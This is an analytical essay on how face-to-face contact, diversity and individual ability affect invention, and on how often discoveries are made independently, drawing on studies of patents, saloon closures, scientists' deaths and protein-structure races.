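In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used patent citations to look for ideas passing between people in the same place. For each patent that cited an earlier one, they found a control patent from the same period and field that did not cite it. The citing patents came from the same metropolitan area as the cited patent more often than the controls did. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, put the difference at 3.2 to 7.5 percentage points, excluding firms' citations of their own patents.

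The controls were meant to account for the clustering of similar firms. A semiconductor firm in California will cite other Californian firms even if its engineers never speak to anyone at those firms, because so much semiconductor work happens there. In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean matched patents by much narrower fields, and most of the evidence for local learning within the United States disappeared. Atkin and colleagues also mention a finding that the citations examiners add are as local as those applicants supply. Examiners have no reason to know what people in an inventor's town are talking about, so at least some of the clustering of citations must come from similar work being done in the same places.

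### When the saloons closed

Before national Prohibition began in 1920, many American counties could decide for themselves whether to allow saloons. When a state then banned saloons everywhere, only its "wet" counties lost them, because its "dry" counties had already banned them. In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) compared patenting in the two groups before and after state bans. He used counties that had kept the same law for at least five years, and in his main sample they had also voted in line with it in the state referendum. These restrictions made it less likely that a change in local attitudes explained the results.

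Patenting in the wet counties fell by 8 to 18 percent relative to the dry ones. In the main sample, it fell by 3.7 patents per million residents from an average of 24. The drop was largest in the first three years, and patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years. The Cato Institute's *Bar Talk*, a 2023 summary of a later version of the study, gives a drop of 13 to 35 percent, so the estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the analysis.

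Saloons are a plausible source of inventions. The most common occupations among inventors in 1910 included laborer, machinist and carpenter, and some saloons catered to a single trade, under names such as "Mechanics' Exchange".

Several checks support the idea that closing saloons caused the drop in patenting. Patenting didn't fall in wet counties when a state referendum on prohibition failed. Patenting by women, who rarely went to saloons, barely fell. The drop was larger in counties with more bartenders per person and smaller in those with more barbershops, where men could also talk.

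Besides conversation, however, inventors lost the services of saloonkeepers, who cashed paychecks, lent money and passed on news of jobs. Losing these services could also have made it harder to develop an invention. The result for women doesn't rule out this explanation, because women hadn't used those services either. The result for barbershops is more useful for separating the two explanations, since barbers presumably offered plenty of conversation but little credit.

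Patenting by people who had patented before the bans did not recover within five years, even though total patenting in their counties did. Other inventors must have accounted for the recovery. That fits the claim that inventors are replaceable, at least as measured by patent counts, but the inventions changed, with more patents in fields that had been less common in the county. The effect on inventors' partnerships is less clear. In the 2021 version, repeat inventors moved away from their old partners and toward new ones, but in the 2023 summary, they kept working with old partners and had trouble finding new ones.

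### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

Atkin and colleagues used smartphone locations from 2016 and 2017 to follow about 51,500 people who worked at patenting firms in Silicon Valley. They counted a meeting whenever workers from two firms were in the same square, roughly the size of a city block, during the same half hour. This count must include many pairs of people who never noticed each other.

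Firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more. But engineers arrange meetings with people they want to learn from, so the citations might explain the meetings. To address this problem, Atkin and colleagues used the movements of people who worked nearby to predict how often workers from two firms would run into each other. They included only nearby workers whose industries never cited each other and traded little with each other, and only meetings more than five kilometers from either firm. If a cook who works near Apple and a laboratory scientist who works near Google often end up in the same shopping mall, Apple's and Google's own employees probably do too, for reasons unrelated to patents.

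On this estimate, 25 percent fewer meetings would reduce citations by 7.9 percent. Atkin and colleagues calculated that if half of office workers stayed at home permanently, meetings would fall by 35 percent and citations by about 12 percent.

The method works only if the data on neighbors reflect the geography of a city and nothing else. Atkin and colleagues allowed for distance, travel time and differences in the education, income and race of each firm's workers, but they can't exclude every similarity between firms. They also acknowledge that a firm might cite the people it meets instead of others it would have cited. The study is therefore stronger evidence that knowledge travels through meetings than that meetings produce more inventions.

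Studies of air travel test the effect of contact over longer distances. Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé reported in 2020 that chemists in two cities collaborated 30 to 110 percent more after a low-cost airline began flying between the cities. Stefan Pauly and Fernando Stipanicic (2022) studied the arrival of passenger jets and found that faster travel increased citations between distant places and the number of new patents. Airlines are unlikely to choose routes to serve chemists or inventors, although they do favor routes where demand is growing.

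### Surnames and strangers

Posch and colleagues asked whether Americans invented more in counties where people came from more varied families. Their measure was the entropy of surnames:

E = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of a county's residents with surname k. A county with four equally common surnames has an entropy of 2. If 97 percent of residents have one surname and 1 percent have each of the other three, the entropy is only about 0.24, because the next person you meet will almost certainly have the common name. Surnames were a rough guide to what people knew, since people with the same surname tended to have similar occupations and ancestry, and inventors with the same surname tended to patent in similar fields.

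A thriving county might attract both inventors and newcomers, which would make diversity a result of innovation. Posch and colleagues therefore used only the variation in surnames that they could predict from when immigrants with different names reached the United States and which counties were attracting immigrants in general at the time. The same arrivals can raise diversity in a county where their names are rare and lower it where their names are already common.

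Between 1900 and 1940, a one-standard-deviation increase in surname entropy raised patents per resident by 139 percent of their average, and breakthrough patents by 121 percent. One standard deviation is a large difference, roughly that between Manhattan and a Pennsylvania county with two small cities. The results held when Posch and colleagues controlled for population and the number of recent immigrants. Later diversity did not predict earlier patenting, which it would have done if innovation were attracting the newcomers. Among people with the same surname, those in more diverse counties still patented more, so the effect didn't come from a few unusually inventive families.

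Posch, Schulz and Henrich published a revised version, *How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation* (2026), with the same main conclusion. *How local diversity in Germany affects innovation* (2025), by the economist Anna Kremer, also found more patents in German municipalities with more varied surnames, though this is only an association.

None of these studies observed conversations directly. More diverse counties had weaker family ties and less clustering of surnames on the same streets, which suggests more contact between strangers. They also had a wider range of occupations, which could have increased patenting even without more conversation, for example by letting an inventor hire a skilled metalworker nearby.

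### Are big cities more inventive?

In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that patents in American metropolitan areas grow faster than population:

patents ∝ population^1.27

If patents scale with population to the power of 1.27, doubling the population multiplies patents by 2^1.27, or about 2.4, which is about 21 percent more patents per person. Like Kuznets's argument about intellectual contact, this suggests that people become more inventive when more people are around them.

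Statisticians have questioned how much such formulas show. Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2011 that big cities have more of almost everything, so city totals plotted against population will form a neat curve even if city size is a poor predictor of output per person. In his data on income and economic output, other curves fitted about as well, and a city's mix of industries explained much of the advantage of size. In 2016 Jorge Leitão and colleagues showed that assumptions about random variation between cities can affect whether an exponent is found to differ from 1. The exponent also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundaries. Even a perfectly measured curve couldn't show whether big cities make people more inventive or attract people who already are.

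The pandemic allowed a partial test, because dense cities stayed dense while their residents met much less. *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?* (Gaetani, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of dense places in producing novel inventions shrank by 18.5 to 22.9 percent in 2020 and 2021. For example, a lead of 50 percent would have fallen to about 40 percent. Smartphone data suggested that fewer local interactions explained a significant part of the change. Much else changed in those years, so the study can't isolate the effect of contact as well as the saloon closures did, but it suggests that cities' advantage doesn't come only from who lives in them.

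### Why didn't the internet do more?

If innovation depends on how many people are connected, the internet should have increased it greatly. Yet productivity growth in rich countries has been slow for most of the time since the internet spread. Perhaps growth would have been even slower without it, because ideas were getting harder to find. This is hard to test because nearly everyone went online within a few decades, leaving no comparable group without the internet.

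Henrich's archery model also predicts that the gain from adding people grows slowly, because it uses the logarithm of the number of people. Going from a million people to a billion raises the natural logarithm only from 13.8 to 20.7, and in practice nobody can pay attention to a billion people.

Another explanation is that online contact is less useful for coming up with new ideas. Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) studied 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. They defined a breakthrough as work that later researchers cite without also citing the work it built on. Teams whose members worked in different places were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams that worked together, in every field and period and at every team size. Members of remote teams more often shared technical tasks, and less often conceived the research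 together. The result is a correlation, and people may choose to work at a distance on projects that are already well defined. Still, it fits the finding that chance meetings matter. Atkin and colleagues suspect that most useful chance meetings are between acquaintances, such as former colleagues who meet in line for coffee. In these meetings, people can learn things they wouldn't have known to search for online.

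Henrich's answer emphasizes trust and face-to-face contact. He, Posch and Schulz argue that a varied population produces new combinations only if people are willing to share ideas with others unlike themselves, and they found that the benefits of surname diversity largely stayed within a county. He gave Patel a much older example in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. About 6,000 years ago, a population began to spread from northern Australia across most of the continent. Its scattered communities gathered periodically to initiate their young men and stayed together for months, giving them time to form bonds, exchange technology and teach each other.

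Trust can't be the whole explanation, because strangers build on each other's work online. The programmers in Miu's contests copied rivals they had no particular reason to trust. They could run the code and see its score, so they didn't need to trust whoever wrote it. Trust probably matters more when an idea is half-formed or would take months to test.

The internet may also have made people too similar, as full connection did in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* that other studies also consistently favor moderate connection. They then searched for better rules about who should share what, using simulated groups of ten agents that combined elements, such as water and fire to make steam. The best rules led to 37 percent more discoveries than standard patterns of sharing. The advantage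 disappeared when the same agents sent the same number of messages at the same times but with random contents. If people are at all like these agents, a network that gives each person the information they lack would help more than one that only has more links, but popular websites tend to show everyone the same things.

### How large are the effects?

The evidence differs in how well it shows cause.

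| Evidence | Difference in contact | Result | Does it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson | Same metropolitan area | Citing patents 3.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to be local than controls | No |
| Bettencourt, West and colleagues | Twice the population | About 21% more patents per person | No |
| Andrews | Saloons closed | 8 to 18% fewer patents, for a few years | Fairly well |
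| Atkin and colleagues | 25% fewer meetings | 7.9% fewer citations | Fairly well, for citations |
| Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé | Cheap flights between two cities | 30 to 110% more collaborations | Fairly well, for collaboration |
| Posch and colleagues | One standard deviation more surname diversity | 139% more patents per resident | Yes, if the predicted immigration affected patents only through diversity |

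The results for saloons and chance meetings are compatible. Suppose that closing the saloons removed a third of inventors' informal contact, though nobody has measured the real share. If patenting responded to contact as strongly as citations did in Silicon Valley, patenting would fall by about 11 percent, which is within Andrews's range.

The surname effect is about ten times as large. This may be partly because a more diverse county stays that way for decades, whereas drinkers found new places to meet within a few years. Diversity brings new skills as well as new contacts. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the surname estimate includes something besides contact, such as the growth of local industries that attracted immigrants.

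At the rate Atkin and colleagues found, doubling the number of meetings would increase citations by about a fifth. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the jump that extra contacts produced in Henrich's model of how a novelty spreads.

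## How much individual ability matters: evidence since 2010

Contact between people may explain why some places produce more inventions, but it doesn't obviously explain why a few people made one important discovery after another. Newton worked out calculus, the laws of motion, universal gravitation and the composition of white light. The mathematician John von Neumann did founding work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design. In their 2025 interview, Patel raised this objection with Henrich, asking why the same people keep making discoveries if discoveries happen because the right person is in the right laboratory at the right time.

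Equal luck can't explain why some scientists make four or more major discoveries. If 10,000 major discoveries were distributed at random among a million scientists, each would have 0.01 on average, and by the Poisson formula the expected number of scientists with four or more would be about 0.0004. So scientists' chances must be very unequal, but the inequality could come from ability, access to ideas or a good position in a network.

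### Einstein in 1905

Henrich told Patel that he believes genetic differences affect people's chances of making discoveries. But he thinks we often credit a person with what came from their circumstances. His example was special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory that people moving relative to each other measure time and distance differently.

Einstein was a patent clerk in Bern when he developed special relativity. He and a few friends had formed a reading group, the Olympia Academy, and according to Henrich, the books they read contained all the major ideas behind the theory, including the idea that time is relative. At work he assessed devices for synchronizing clocks in different places, which made him think about how long signals take to travel. Henri Poincaré reached the same equations at almost the same time, though Henrich says Poincaré treated them more as a mathematical fix than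 as a fact about time.

This is a good explanation of why somebody found special relativity around 1905, but a weaker one of why it was Einstein. The other members of the Academy read the same books. His friend Michele Besso worked in the same patent office and discussed the problem with him at length, but didn't find the theory.

Einstein published three other famous papers that year, and the reply covers them unevenly.

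| Paper | Main idea | Who else was close? |
|---|---|---|
| Light quanta | Light carries energy in separate packets | Nobody clearly; Planck had used packets of energy in 1900 but didn't think light itself consisted of them |
| Brownian motion | Tiny particles in a liquid jiggle because molecules hit them | William Sutherland published the same diffusion formula in 1905, and Marian Smoluchowski his own theory in 1906 |
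| Special relativity | Time and distance depend on motion | Poincaré |
| Mass and energy | E = mc² | It follows from special relativity, so the same circumstances help explain it |

When Patel asked about Einstein's other papers, Henrich said that "obviously he's a special individual". He added that Einstein's intuition later failed, since he spent decades resisting quantum mechanics. That shows a very able person can be wrong for a long time, but it doesn't explain how Einstein achieved so much in 1905.

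The rivals in the table suggest that other physicists could have done Einstein's work on at least two of these subjects. But it would have taken different people for each, which fits Merton's view that a genius was worth several other scientists. I think Henrich's reply works for any single discovery but mostly doesn't answer the objection about people who make discoveries repeatedly.

### When a star scientist dies

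Sudden deaths give better evidence than biographies of what would have happened without a particular scientist, because they remove the scientist and leave nearly everything else in place. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008; journal publication 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still doing research. They followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' coauthors and compared them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had lived.

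After a star's death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent. The drop took three or four years to become clear and didn't reverse, so grief is an unlikely explanation. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so the total drop in their output equaled the work of about two to four coauthors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

Stars might help their coauthors by giving them ideas or by using their connections. Azoulay and colleagues found no clear sign that coauthors' output fell more after a star's death if the star had sat on a panel that awards grants, had a central position in the network, or had trained them. Output fell most among coauthors who worked on the most similar topics. The drop also seemed larger when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. These results suggest that stars helped more through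 ideas than through connections, although a star could have done favors that the data don't capture, such as putting in a word with a journal editor. The results also don't show where the ideas came from. A star with 47 coauthors hears many ideas from others and may partly be passing them on.

A star scientist's death can also set back coauthors without setting back science as a whole. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the star's last five years, they treated the papers closest to it in subject as a small subfield. They then compared these 3,076 subfields with others whose stars were still alive.

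The number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent, while the number by everyone else rose by about 9 percent. Within five years, the increase fully offset the decline. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate number became highly cited.

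The stars had apparently not used formal power to keep newcomers out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Newcomers arrived mainly after the most accomplished stars died, so perhaps they had been reluctant to compete with those stars.

The subfields therefore replaced the stars' circles within a few years, at least in the number of papers. But the newcomers did different work, and nobody knows whether they found what the stars would have found. They might also have written equally good papers in the fields they came from. Still, the result suggests that a brilliant scientist may add less to a field than their papers indicate, if their presence keeps other able people away.

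### The dismissals of 1933

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons that had little to do with the work of those who remained. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used records from 1925 to 1938 to follow the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. Losing colleagues in their own department, even very distinguished ones, didn't make them less productive.

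Another version of the study, *Peer Effects in Science*, reports that professors' output did depend strongly on the quality of their coauthors, and that the quality of local faculty mattered a great deal to doctoral students. This fits the evidence from the deaths of star scientists, whose coauthors at the same institution lost no more output than distant ones. Established scientists can get ideas from people elsewhere who work on the same problems, while students still depend on the faculty in their own department.

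Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. A 10 percent loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted. A 10 percent loss of physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. German universities evidently found good scientists much harder to replace than laboratories. The world lost less than Germany did, because many dismissed scientists continued their research abroad.

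### Ability before the career begins

Stars and professors have already succeeded, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from ability. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) started earlier in people's lives, with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which high-school students solve six problems for up to 42 points. They traced all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000.

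Each additional point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. A ten-point lead at about age eighteen predicted roughly 50 percent more citations. Gold medalists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best departments. That ratio is imprecise because only about nine participants (0.2 percent) won one. In a later study of Olympiads, Agarwal and Gaule found that about one in fifty gold medalists wins a major science prize, 40 times the rate for MIT undergraduates.

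Olympiad scores reflect training as well as inborn ability, and Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate the two. Among participants with the same score, those from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries and received 56 percent fewer citations. Some may have preferred better-paid work, but poorer universities and fewer opportunities probably account for part of the gap. Ability and circumstances both seem to matter a great deal, even among some of the world's best young mathematicians.

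Agarwal and Gaule also suggest that other mathematicians can't easily replace this lost work. Their data don't test that, because a count of papers can't show whether somebody else would have proved the same theorems.

### Growing up near inventors

Many children with unusual ability never reach an Olympiad. *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in early test scores explained relatively little of this gap.

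Exposure to inventors explained more. Children who grew up around inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in that technology, and girls were more likely to do so if those inventors were women. This suggests that role models or personal contacts mattered, since better schools would presumably help children invent in any technology.

Bell and colleagues also found that women and people from disadvantaged backgrounds were as underrepresented among high-impact inventors as among inventors in general. If the obstacles stopped only people with minor ideas, these groups would make up a larger share of high-impact inventors than of all inventors. Bell and colleagues conclude that America has many "lost Einsteins", though the number is unknown because childhood test scores can't identify who would have become one. Still, the finding makes it harder to assume, as Ekerdt and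 Wu do, that the people best suited to research enter it first. Great inventors may be rare partly because few people with the ability ever meet an inventor.

### Inventors working alone

In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming found that people who invent alone produce fewer breakthroughs and more very poor inventions than teams do. They argue that teams reject bad ideas more rigorously and have more ideas to combine. Compared with contacts outside the team, varied experience within it helped more with avoiding failures than with producing breakthroughs.

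The comparison can't fully separate the effect of collaboration from that of ability, because good inventors may find partners more easily. It also measures breakthroughs per invention rather than per person. Suppose a team of three has a 6 percent chance of a breakthrough with each invention and a lone inventor has a 3 percent chance. Three people who each made one invention alone would produce 0.09 breakthroughs on average, compared with 0.06 if they made one invention together.

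Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, found that lone inventors who have collaborated in the past can outperform teams when an invention can't be divided into separate parts. These inventors work alone on the invention, but they may still be using what they learned from other people.

### Replaceable, but how soon?

Even if someone else would have made a discovery within a few years, its discoverer may have sped it up a great deal. Suppose an ordinary researcher would need 100 years on average to solve a problem. If ten such researchers work on it independently, each with a constant chance of success, the average wait for the first solution is ten years. The table shows what happens when one more person joins them.

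| Speed of the extra researcher | Average wait with 10 others | Average wait with 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 10 years | 1 year |
| Ordinary | 9.1 years | 0.99 years |
| 10 times as fast | 5 years | 0.91 years |
| 100 times as fast | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |

The fastest researcher brings the solution forward by about nine years when ten others are working on the problem, but by only six months when a hundred others are. The value of a very able researcher therefore depends on how many other people are working on the same problem. In both cases someone else would eventually have found the solution, so the discoverer contributes the benefit of having it earlier, not its full value.

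The time the fastest researcher saves can add up over several discoveries. Suppose ten discoveries each build on the one before, and ten ordinary researchers work on each in turn. They will take 100 years on average to make all ten, but only about nine if the fastest researcher joins them throughout. The ordinary researchers would eventually have made every discovery themselves, but the fastest researcher brings the last one forward by about 91 years. If the ten problems are separate and each has its own ten researchers, solving them all takes about 29 years on average without the fastest researcher and about seven with that researcher's help, a gain of 22 years.

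These figures assume that the extra researcher speeds up the work that is causing the delay. If everyone is waiting for a better telescope, a faster thinker saves no time. At the other extreme, if ordinary researchers have no chance of solving the problem, they will never make up for the absence of the person who can.

As with Mendel's laws, making a discovery early matters little until other people use it. Many physicists doubted Einstein's idea that light came in packets until X-ray experiments in the early 1920s. Another physicist could perhaps have proposed it ten years after he did without much delaying its acceptance.

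## How common independent discovery is: counts from complete records

An exceptional researcher saves little time by solving a problem that somebody else is about to solve, so the value of such people depends partly on how often that happens. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton couldn't estimate how often, because they collected multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) without counting the discoveries made by only one. Later researchers started with whole populations of scientists, patents or papers and looked for multiples among them. Most of their estimates fall between 0.02 percent and 8 percent, far below what the famous examples suggest.

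### What scientists reported

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone else had ever published their results before they could, which scientists now call being scooped. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reports that 63 percent said they had been scooped at least once, and 16 percent more than once.

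A career includes many projects, however, and only 1.2 percent said somebody had already scooped their current one. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. The two results are compatible, because at that risk per project, a scientist who completes 40 projects has a 64 percent chance of being scooped at least once.

Hagstrom, who published his results in 1974, had to rely on scientists' own judgment of whether a rival's result was the same as theirs.

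### Who invented the light bulb?

The law professor Mark Lemley reached a very different conclusion in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011; journal publication 2012), arguing that almost every significant new technology is invented by two or more independent teams at about the same time. American law denies patents for inventions that would be obvious to ordinary people in the field, since a patent is supposed to reward something others wouldn't have done. By that standard, if Lemley is right, few inventions would deserve a patent.

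Some of his evidence can't support a claim about a proportion, such as "almost all." He cites Ogburn and Thomas as finding that inventors rarely have an idea nobody else develops, but their list contains only multiples. He also cites evidence that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. But patent owners sue over only a small share of patents, and a product can infringe part of a patent without being the same invention.

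His case histories are more persuasive. For example, one historian identified eight inventors of the steamboat, and the US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had independently invented telegraphs.

The light bulb is harder to classify. William Sawyer and Albon Man patented a lamp with a carbonized paper filament, and Lemley credits them with inventing the light bulb. In his account, Edison found a better filament, bamboo, and was better at manufacturing and selling lamps. The business scholar John Howells and the technology executive Ron Katznelson replied on the patent-law site IPWatchdog that the courts had held Sawyer and Man's patent invalid and that the lamps lasted only a few hours.

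The Supreme Court rejected Sawyer and Man's patent largely because it claimed every fibrous material when they had made only a few work, so the ruling doesn't show that they had no lamp. The stronger objection is the short life of the lamps, since one that burns out within hours is a poor substitute for one that lasts for weeks. More than twenty inventors preceded Edison if "light bulb" means any glowing filament in a glass vessel, but far fewer did if it means a lamp worth buying, though Joseph Swan, whose company merged with Edison's British business, was probably one of them.

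Lemley replied, also on IPWatchdog, that his critics had wrongly claimed he denied that Edison and the Wright brothers contributed anything inventive. He described invention as sequential improvement, which Howells and Katznelson said was a different claim from simultaneous invention. They were right, and the difference affects whether an inventor was replaceable. If two people make the same lamp at the same time, either would have been enough, but if one improves on the other's lamp, we need both, or someone else who would have made the missing improvement.

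### Two counts of patents

Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, as Bell and Gray did, the patent office could open an "interference" to decide who had been first. The economists Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02 percent.

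That figure is probably much too low. An interference required an examiner to notice the overlap, and inventors who had already seen a rival's product had little reason to apply for a patent.

A looser test gives a much higher figure. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14 percent as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Many of those applicants could still get a patent by narrowing their claims, so Clancy estimates that at most about 8 percent of the patents were really reinvented over the following decade. That estimate may still be too high, because some applicants may have been adapting an invention they knew about, or too low, because some people who would have reinvented something found the patent first.

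### Races to find the shape of a protein

The best data come from structural biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape can take months or years. Two teams that succeed with the same protein should get nearly the same answer, so it is easier to tell whether they made the same discovery than it is with steam turbines or light bulbs.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, an almost complete collection of known protein structures. Most journals require scientists to upload a structure before they publish it. The data bank then keeps it secret until publication, usually for two to six months. If a team uploads its structure while a rival's is still secret, it can't have copied the rival's from the data bank. The data bank releases unpublished structures after a year,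 so the record includes teams that lost a race and gave up on publishing.

Hill and Stein counted a race when two or more teams uploaded structures of the same protein, or of proteins whose amino-acid chains were at least 50 percent alike, before the first structure became public. The first team to have its structure released won, and the others were scooped.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure on March 27, 2013, a week before the Leiden team. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The two structures were nearly identical. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

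There were 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5 percent of the 67,297 structures in the study. A project had about a 2.9 percent chance of being scooped between upload and publication. By contrast, Price's chance model with μ equal to 1 predicts that 42 percent of discoveries will be multiples.

Including teams that were further behind would nearly triple the rate, to roughly 8 percent. Among projects with known dates, 979 losing teams had already uploaded their structures when a rival's became public, and another 1,778 had collected their X-ray data but had not yet finished.

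These slower teams are close to what Merton meant by forestalled multiples. They took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already uploaded their structures, and used the extra time to add other structures or study what the protein does. They were also more likely to use an existing structure to help solve their own. A historian who read only the published papers might not realize that both teams had set out to make the same discovery.

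### What losing a race costs

Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners, which was still about 44 percent of the pair's citations. They were also about 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal. Scooped scientists received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and the drop was larger for those early in their careers.

Reputation also affected credit. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, whereas a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. This could make discoveries look more dependent on famous people than they are, because readers remember the famous laboratory even when it came second. Teams from the highest-ranked universities won only slightly more often, and the winner was hard to predict.

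Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical project. On average, the biologists put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 percent, and they expected to lose 59 percent of the citations if they were scooped. The actual rate of scooping was 2.9 percent overall and 8.1 percent for the most comparable projects, in which at least one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. These scientists thought their rivals were much closer than they were, so hurry to publish may be weaker evidence of close rivals than Merton took it to be. Part of the gap between the estimated and actual rates may be due to definition, since the biologists may have counted any competing paper on the same protein as a scoop.

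### Why famous discoveries have more discoverers

Most fields don't have questions with one right answer, so researchers have to look for other signs of independent discovery. In 2020, Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Such a term usually meant somebody had brought in an idea from another field, which makes this a count of recombinations. Of the 3,488 terms that remained in use, 197, or 5.6 percent, appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced. Clancy thinks the true rate is closer to 2 or 3 percent, because the same author sometimes wrote both papers. Two papers can also use the same word for different purposes.

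Important results are more likely to be discovered independently by more than one team. Protein structures involved in races received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Scientists can often tell in advance which proteins will matter, for example because they occur in humans, and many more teams work on those. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Hagstrom similarly found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have been scooped, even after he allowed for how many papers they had written.

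Multiples can therefore be rare in ordinary work even if they are common in famous work. Suppose a field produces 1,000 results, of which 10 are famous. If 60 percent of the famous results and 2 percent of the rest are multiples, then fewer than 3 percent of all the results are multiples, but a historian who studies only the famous ones will find that most of them are.

Only part of the difference comes from the number of people working on a problem. Historians also look harder for rivals to famous inventors and describe famous inventions more broadly.

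Clancy concludes that discoverers are hardest to replace when nobody can see an idea's importance in advance. Few people look for such ideas, so if the discoverer gives up, it may be a very long time before somebody else finds the idea.

### How long would a replacement take?

A rate of simultaneous discovery doesn't directly show whether someone else would have made the same discovery later. Clancy estimates this roughly by assuming that a year-long project has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being scooped. If its researchers dropped it and the yearly risk stayed the same, there would be a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else would publish the result within twenty years. For an important idea with a 10 percent yearly risk, that chance would be 12 percent.

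This probably understates the yearly risk for proteins, because the 2.9 percent chance of being scooped applies only to the few months between upload and publication. If that period lasts four months and the risk stays constant, there is only a 17 percent chance that nobody else would publish the structure within twenty years.

But the risk probably varies between projects. Suppose one protein in ten has a 29 percent risk every four months and the other nine have none. The average is still 2.9 percent, but after twenty years other people would have solved only about 10 percent of the structures. The same measured rate could therefore mean that others would soon repeat most of the work or hardly any of it.

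Wars provide another kind of test, because they can stop scientists from hearing about each other's results. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent from its prewar level. Titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike each year until the war ended.

The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Isolated communities evidently don't make all the same discoveries within a few decades, but this may be because they choose different problems rather than because they fail at the same ones.

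### Do disruptive papers come in multiples?

Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's claim of inevitability on breakthroughs from every field. They identified breakthroughs with the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it cites:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.88, because later scientists cited it without also citing the work it replaced, Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken three-stranded model.

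Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and identified each one's most-cited reference. They counted papers as multiples if they displaced the same reference. The distribution of group sizes had a long tail of large groups, which would be extremely rare under a Poisson distribution. The same pattern appeared in Merton's collection, Simonton's later collection of 1,434 multiples, and the Protein Data Bank. They concluded that Merton was wrong about the distribution, but they agreed with him that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

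The long tail is weak support for inevitability. It could arise because some problems attract many researchers while many others attract very few. In Li and colleagues' data, it could also arise because some references are far more popular than others, which would make some groups large even if no two papers made the same discovery. They count 624 multiples but don't say what share of breakthroughs were singletons. If each of the 624 had two papers, they would account for only about a tenth of the 12,564.

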